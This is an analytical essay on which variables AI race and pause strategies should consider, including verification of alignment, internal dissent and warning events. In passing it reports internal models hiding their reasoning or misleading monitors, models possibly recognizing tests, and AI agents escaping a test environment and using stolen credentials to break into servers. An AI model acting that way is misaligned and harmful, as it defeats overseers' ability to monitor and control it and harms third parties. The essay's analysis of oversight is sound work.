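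Public measures of the lag could also become less accurate. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did this, the best public score would stop rising and open-weight models would catch up with it, so the measured lag would shrink even if the real lead was growing.

Outside inspection solves only part of the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company can reasonably want this, but it means some of the best evidence about a lead stays secret because publishing it could shorten the lead.

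Uncertainty may also have a benefit. Roussel and colleagues expect a mutual pause would be stable in more cases if states were unsure how far ahead or behind they were, which fits the 2013 race model. A leader that doubts its lead has more reason to avoid pausing alone, but perhaps also more reason to accept a joint pause.

### Whether anyone can tell that a model is aligned

Advice to use a lead for safety work assumes that someone will know when the work has succeeded. Whether anyone will know is a separate question from how hard the work is, but most frameworks combine the two.

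Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One is that models are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Among its limitations, the report lists that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report's conclusion but not with much of the support for it. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher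 risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto it but redacted nothing. The review's main finding matters for strategy because limited ability keeps a model safe only temporarily. A more capable model could be dangerous even if it was no worse aligned than the last one.

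How much a developer learns from a clean test result depends on how often its tests catch misaligned models. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is misaligned, and its tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch half of all misaligned models, a clean result lowers the developer's estimate from 20% to 11%. If they catch 90%, it lowers the estimate to about 2%. Three months of safety work that ends with a clean result is therefore worth much more with the better tests.

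Detection may be getting harder. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. Anyone who advises a leader to slow down for a few months, as Aschenbrenner does, would have to say what happens if the tests are still inconclusive by then. Advocates of a long halt would have less to change, since they already accept that no one knows how long the work will take.

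### Disagreement inside the leader

Race models usually describe a leader's intentions with one number, such as enmity. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model, which treats each nation as a rational actor even though its decisions come from many people pursuing their own goals, such as members of a ruling party trying to win the next election.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why this can matter. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no further details.

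The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also says they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

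Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. If OpenAI's is, the company was enforcing the kind of secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants from every American laboratory. If the researchers' is, it punished people for helping outsiders judge how dangerous its systems are. The same confidentiality rules can protect a lead and conceal a risk, so a plan that tightens them also needs a protected way for staff to report danger.

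The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on a leak. If staff were afraid to speak, the committee might never hold its vote. MAIM depends less on whistleblowers because states plan to learn about rival projects mainly through spying.

Public statements are a poor substitute for inside evidence of an AI developer's intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown. He may want to slow down only when competitors do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or he may not intend to slow down at all. A rival government has to plan for both possibilities.

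### Warnings that are late or unclear

Five frameworks make definite assumptions about warning events, such as that a leak will alert the public or that governments will notice the danger on their own. Events in 2026 support the idea that warnings will occur. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

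METR published a detailed report on the incident in late August. At the end of September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Painter (2026) argued there, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. So the warning got political attention within about three months. But a hearing doesn't change what a developer gains by racing, and Tan's model implies that a warning has little effect until new rules change that gain.

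Warnings can also be ambiguous. Between its last two risk reports, Anthropic updated its early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published this judgment on November 5, 113 days after July 15, which is longer than the 93-day lag of the best open-weight model. A follower could therefore have reached roughly the same level by the time outsiders heard that an alarm might have gone off.

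A delay like this would affect Amodei's plan, which calls for stricter rules as evidence of danger grows. If the evidence arrives months late, the rules will suit an earlier and safer generation of models. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing triggers in advance, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They think companies are best placed to measure this but may not want to share the results while competing, so a government would probably have to require disclosure. Barnett and Scher's advice would change less, because they want governments to build the means to stop AI development before a clear warning arrives.

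### Legitimacy and states outside the leading pair

Legitimacy matters little when the advice is to hold back, since a company needs no public mandate to pause. It matters more when the advice is to use power, because a coalition that intends to impose safety rules on the world needs some reason besides force for other countries to obey.

The proposal to keep the strongest models inside AI companies raises the same problem. It would prevent outsiders from misusing the models, and companies could still sell products that offer some of the benefits. But a few executives would decide how to use the world's most powerful systems, and nobody outside the companies would have given them that authority. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe either.

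Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it is safe. They also cite polling in which 64% of Americans said developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable. They treat public opinion as evidence that people see losing control as increasingly harmful. Public opinion could also affect whether a pause lasts, because a government that signed one without public support might lose office to opponents who would end it. A model that covers only one decision cannot include this later reversal.

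Roussel and colleagues justify including only two states by pointing out that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. Looking only at computing power, this argument is weaker than it seems, because companies outside the United States and China control about 20% of the world's total, twice as much as Chinese companies. That 20% is split among countries, so it doesn't amount to a third competitor, but it is enough to matter in an agreement that lasts for years, especially when any country can download a model about three months behind the public frontier. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be stable in fewer cases when there are more players.

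Gan's advice on monitoring would have to change if a third country could start from a published model while the first two paused. This possibility would not change the advice to a company considering a three-month pause, because the leading open-weight models in Raschka's comparison are Chinese and American, and no other country appears close enough to overtake the leader in three months.

### Why authors omit the same variables

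The most obvious reason frameworks omit these variables is that they are hard to measure, but that can't be the only reason. Researchers can count the days between two benchmark scores, and they have no comparable measure of legitimacy. Yet a rival's intentions are harder to observe than a third country's data centers, and authors vary intentions almost twice as often as the role of other states.

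The intended reader probably matters more. Sullivan and Feldman write for American officials, who have little use for a plan that starts from the question of whether they can be trusted. The roadmap for a leading AI company similarly assumes that its reader is responsible and willing to slow down. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast but make different decisions because they weigh security and innovation differently. The official and the investor would also want different variables in the forecast.

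Omissions that come from loyalty to one actor are harder to correct. Someone who wants the United States to win has little reason to examine how an American government might abuse its victory, and tends to treat other countries only as helpers, customers or thieves. Loyalty doesn't make these omissions inevitable, though. Amodei wants democracies to lead but also plans for the possibility that they will abuse their lead.

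Authors also know that a published forecast can change what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. Optimistic forecasts about AI can similarly attract money and speed up development. An author might therefore leave out a possibility for fear of encouraging it. For instance, a confident prediction that China would break any treaty could help prevent a treaty from being signed.

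This is a reason to present a variable carefully, but rarely a reason to omit it. *AI 2040* publishes the odds that its own agreement will collapse. Opponents can quote those odds against the plan, but readers need them to judge whether the plan moves too slowly.

### The case for a short list

A variable is a poor guide to a decision if nobody can observe it beforehand. An official who learns that a strategy works only if the rival is sincere still cannot test the rival's sincerity. Trying to judge it may delay an urgent choice or lead the official to treat a guess as a measurement.

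Variables also tend to be correlated. Two governments that trust each other will find it easier to arrange inspections, and both will probably have noticed the same warnings. If twelve variables mostly reflect three underlying conditions, a planner who varies all twelve independently will spend most of their time on combinations that are very unlikely to occur.

Other variables may be measurable and independent but still not affect the choice. For example, a company should protect its models from terrorists whether alignment is easy or hard and whichever country is ahead, so its security plan doesn't need to address either question.

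Frameworks with few variables are also easier to prove wrong. With twelve variables, a supporter of racing and a supporter of a halt can each find a combination that favors their view, and almost no evidence will change either's mind. The 2013 race model was simple enough for Emery-Xu and colleagues to show exactly when its conclusion about information failed. Nobody could correct Dafoe's agenda in this way, because it treats so many things as variables and draws few conclusions.

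Of the frameworks that use few variables, the one by Roussel and colleagues is the most careful. They call their four variables "a minimal set needed to analyze the moratorium question" and justify each one. Without the capability gap, for example, the model could not distinguish between a leader pausing from a position of strength and a follower tempted to cut corners. They warn that adding variables could make the model harder to understand and less widely applicable.

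This defense is largely right for the paper's question, which is whether a pause can be in a state's own interest. But a set of variables can be too small for a different question even if every variable in it is necessary. The paper suggests seven ways to extend the model, including more players and uncertainty about the capability gap. It also notes in passing that even if both states wanted a pause, it could be unfeasible without a way to verify an agreement. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement would need a variable for verification, which the equations leave out.

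### When a variable earns its place

A variable should be on the list if leaving it out would probably lead a particular reader to make a costly mistake that the reader could have avoided. As a rough formula:

Value of including a variable = chance that it makes the current advice wrong × chance that the reader can respond in time × loss avoided

Some variables move together, so the first term should count only mistakes that the rest of the list would not reveal. The second term allows for variables that nobody can measure. A developer that can't tell whether its model is aligned can still limit what the model can do, so uncertainty about alignment may belong on the list even when no test can resolve it.

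Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans to pause alone for three months. There is a 20% chance that its lead is too short, which would cause a loss of 100 unless it changed its plan. If considering uncertainty about its lead gives the company a 50% chance of discovering the problem and changing its plan, including that variable is worth 10. If there is only a 1% chance that a third country would overtake it, including other states is worth 0.5, assuming the same loss and the same chance of changing the plan. If the time and attention needed to consider each extra variable are valued at 2, the company should include the first and ignore the second. For a ten-year agreement, the chance that a third country would cause the plan to fail might be 40%. Including other states would then be worth 20, so they would clearly belong on the list.

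The table applies the test to three readers. The entries are judgments.

| Variable | Company considering a three-month pause alone | United States negotiating a ten-year pause with China | Another country choosing between an American service and a downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the lead | Include: the lead may be too short | Include: it affects the terms each side will accept | Include: it affects how much ability the downloadable model gives up |
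| Whether anyone can check alignment | Include: it determines when the pause can end | Include: it determines when to relax the limits | Leave out: it is a problem with both options |
| Dissent inside the leader | Include: staff may know that the work is unfinished | Include: staff may report cheating | Leave out |
| Warning events | Leave out: the company already accepts the danger | Include: they affect public support | Include: one could lead Washington to cut off the service |
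| Legitimacy | Leave out: a pause needs no mandate | Include: the agreement has to survive elections | Include: it affects whether Washington can end access without explanation |
| Other states | Leave out: none is close enough | Include: they could host developers who want to escape the limits | Include: several could share the cost of running a model |

The negotiators need all six variables because their commitment lasts ten years, and more can go wrong in that time. The company can manage with three, but it would need more for a longer pause. If it stopped for two years, it would have to consider whether another country could catch up and whether its own government would let it keep waiting.
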